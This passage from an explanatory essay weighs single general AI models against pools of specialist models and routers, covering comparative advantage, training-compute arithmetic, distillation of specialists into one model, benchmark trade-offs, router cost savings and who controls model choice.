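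Much of the case for specialists rests on analogies with markets, cells and human professions. One is David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which says that two producers gain by specialising even if one is better at everything. The theory depends on the better producer having limited time. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still hires him because typing would take time from her legal work. But a company can run a second copy of a model. If model A is better than model B at both mathematics and contracts, sending every query to A gives the most correct answers. Ricardo's argument applies when A is expensive or too few copies are available, so it supports using a pool of models to reduce costs more than to improve accuracy.

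Quirke and colleagues also answer the objection that general models are good enough, saying that specialised systems consistently do better in high-stakes and knowledge-intensive fields. The measured gains from routers are more modest, usually a few percentage points over the best single model.

*Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025) makes an economic argument for training many small models instead of one large one. Training computation is roughly proportional to a model's number of weights times its number of training tokens. The best number of tokens also grows in proportion to the number of weights, so the total computation grows with the square of the model's size. The computation for one model with 500 billion weights could instead train 100 models with 50 billion weights each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each. The 10,000 small models would have 100 times as many weights in total,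 and each would take much less computation to run.

The same rule means the small models need 100 times as much text in total. At 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb, the large model trains on 10 trillion tokens, while the small ones train on 100 billion each, or 1,000 trillion in total. Few specialties have 100 billion tokens of their own, so the small models would have to share a lot of general text, and many of their weights would store the same general knowledge. Drexler notes that fine-tuning an existing model avoids some of the costs of specialisation, but somebody still has to train the general model first.

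Drexler expects large models to remain, but to specialise in understanding requests and coordinating other systems. His example is Biomni, in which a language model directs 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. This weakens the contrast between one general model and a pool of specialists, because the general model becomes the router. His essay also gives figures on how widely industry has adopted such systems, but they can't support the argument because he took them from an AI-written summary that he says he didn't check.

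### Is general intelligence one method or many?

A more basic disagreement, argued for years in online forums, is whether general intelligence is one method or a collection of narrow ones. If one efficient method works for most real problems, improving it should improve performance everywhere. If general intelligence is a collection, progress in one field transfers little to others, and each new field needs its own work.

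Defenders of the ensemble view point to the brain. Some people lose the ability to recognise faces but still recognise objects, and a few have the opposite problem. Six-month-old babies tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. Defenders also cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that, averaged over all possible problems, every search method does equally well. The usual reply is that real problems share regularities that one method might exploit, so they aren't a random sample of all possible problems.

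The evidence from the brain also fits a third view, in which one general learning process produces many specialised skills. In people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision can take on other work, such as reading Braille, so a narrow skill can come from a general process. A language model with adapters also fits this view fairly well, since general training produces the base and each adapter is narrow.

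Kilov defends a version of the ensemble view against David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who argue in a 2025 paper that intelligence means doing "more with less", as when a physicist uses the inverse square law for both gravity and electric charge. Kilov replies that this standard would exclude most human experts. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a picture book, and expert accountants had more trouble than novices applying a tax law that replaced an old one. If we still call such people intelligent, he argues, we should say the same of an "archipelago of experts", a system of millions of narrow modules with no unifying principle.

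This argument is about what should count as general intelligence, and it gives little reason to build a pool of specialist models. Kilov says that current language models already work as large collections of specialised patterns, so a single model can be an archipelago too. Human experts are narrow partly because practice takes years, and that limit applies much less to a model that can train on law and cardiology together. A pool of specialists would also still need a way to send each query to the right one. Kilov also says that recognising the kind of problem often takes specialist knowledge, which would make routing harder.

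A related dispute is whether generality has any value of its own. If a set of narrow systems could do everything that a general one can, it is hard to say what would be missing. The usual answer is the ability to handle tasks that nobody foresaw, but that is just another useful ability, whose value depends on how often such tasks come up. If a pool of specialists gets 95% on familiar kinds of query and 20% on new kinds, while a general model gets 85% on both, the general model is more accurate overall once more than about 13% of queries are new. A public text box might reach that share, but a hospital that reads the same type of scan all day may never do so.

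### Training specialists and then combining them

A developer can also use specialists during training and release a single model. Robotics provides an early example. Tang, Akinola and colleagues (2024), in *AutoMate*, trained a separate policy for each of 100 pairs of parts that a robot arm had to fit together. They then trained one policy for 20 of the pairs, in several stages:

1. The new policy copied recordings of the specialists' successful attempts.
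2. It made its own attempts, and the specialists supplied the action they would have taken in each situation it reached.
3. It practised by reinforcement learning, with easier starting positions at first and harder ones later.

| Training of the single policy | Success in simulation, % |
|---|---|
| Copying only | 28.8 |
| Copying and correction by specialists | 31.1 |
| The same, then practice | 52.9 |
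| The same, then practice that starts with easier positions | 80.4 |
| Practice that starts with easier positions, without specialists | 48.4 |

Copying the specialists worked poorly by itself but gave the single policy a very good starting point for practice. On a real robot, the single policy succeeded in 84.5% of 200 trials and the specialists in 86.5%, a difference of four trials. However, the single policy received a description of the parts' shapes, which identified the task.

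Language model developers now use much the same procedure. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in late 2025, DeepSeek trained specialists from one base model in six areas, including mathematics, programming and web search. The specialists then generated training examples for the final model. DeepSeek reported that a model trained on these examples performed only marginally worse than the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning removed nearly all of the remaining difference. Zhipu built GLM-4.5 in a similar way from three specialists, one each for reasoning, acting as an agent and general chat.

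Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, from around the same time, used a method closer to AutoMate's correction stage. The student model writes its own answer, and the specialist for that subject scores each token. If the student gave a token probability p and the specialist gives it probability q, the training signal is

log q − log p

Suppose the student generates a token it gave a probability of 0.5, but the specialist gives that token only 0.1. The signal is then about −1.6, so training makes the token less likely. The student gets feedback on its own mistakes, which might never appear in a specialist's answers. Engineers still have to decide which specialist scores which prompt, so this method uses task labels during training, although the finished model has to work without them.

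Training one model in many skills sometimes slightly lowers its accuracy on the hardest tasks. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 (2025) gives the 32-billion-weight model's scores after successive stages of training, in which it learned to reason at length, then to give quick answers as well, and then to do a broad range of general tasks. Its score fell from 83.8% to 81.9% and then 81.4% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 68.4% to 67.2% and then 65.7% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. However, it became better at following instructions and using tools. Alibaba suggested that the broader training had weakened the specialised skills, but accepted this for the sake of versatility.

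Three months later, Alibaba split the two modes into separate models, saying that this would give the best quality. On the 2025 AIME, the largest reasoning model's score rose from 81.5% to 92.3%, and its quick counterpart's rose from 24.7% to 70.3%. Both models had also received further training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the split.

In September 2024, DeepSeek merged its chat and coding models into DeepSeek-V2.5. Compared with the earlier coding model, the merged one rose from 87.2% to 89% on HumanEval but fell from 19% to 16.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs. In August 2025, DeepSeek merged its separate reasoning model, R1, into its main line with V3.1. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and split off a coding version, GPT-5-Codex, in September. These changes suggest that neither general models nor specialists have a large and lasting advantage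 in accuracy. The better choice seems to change with training methods and with what customers are buying.

### What deployed routers save

Cloudflare announced its router in *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (Cloudflare, 2026) at the end of September. The figures that InfoQ reported in October come from Cloudflare's own benchmark, and the other detailed figures also come from a company that makes a router:

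| Test | Cost saved, % | Result compared with the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's benchmark | about 67 | success rate ten points lower than Opus 5.5 |
| LiteLLM, 21 command-line tasks | 27 | same number solved as Opus 5 |
| LiteLLM, 8,399 RouterArena queries | 74.5 | 87.3% of the quality |

None of these routers did better than the strong model, so the evidence for buying one is that it saves money. Other companies report smaller savings, up to 30% of the cost of running models, according to Fortune's *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* (2026).

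Whether Cloudflare's trade is a good one depends on what a success is worth. If an Opus request costs c and a success is worth V, the router saves two thirds of c and loses a tenth of V on average. Opus is the better choice when

V > (2/3)c / 0.1 ≈ 6.7c

If a request costs 15 cents, that is one dollar, which may be more than a correct tag for an incoming email is worth. As with running every expert, the threshold is lower if a wrong answer does harm.

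A company should also compare the router with simpler ways to save money, such as using one mid-priced model for everything or sending a random share of queries to a cheap one. LiteLLM's shuffled control shows that a router can cut costs by 58% and still choose no better than chance, because nearly all of the saving comes from using cheaper models more often.

### Who chooses the model?

Control is separate from accuracy and cost, and a router can increase or reduce it. Quirke and colleagues want users to state what matters for each request, such as legal soundness, and to see which model the router picked. A company could also remove a model it no longer trusts without replacing the whole system. A single general model offers less control because its developer decides how to balance qualities such as legal soundness and can change that balance in an update.

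A company that the user has never heard of may choose which model answers. OpenRouter gives customers access to hundreds of models, and its automatic mode uses a router from another company, Not Diamond, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. If an app uses that mode, the app's maker, OpenRouter, Not Diamond and the developer of the chosen model all influence the answer. A provider can also change the routing for millions of people at once, as OpenAI did when it ended automatic switching for its free users.

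Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that a few companies could come to dominate routing. Drexler raises a similar concern, that a model with few abilities of its own could direct enormous resources by coordinating other models. Companies can keep more control over which model is used by writing the routing rules themselves, which Fortune describes as an alternative to automatic selection.

Such rules don't remove the dependence on whoever trained the models. Many specialists are adapted from a small number of general models because training a new one is expensive. Ten specialists from ten suppliers may all be adapted from the same general model and share its errors and licence terms.
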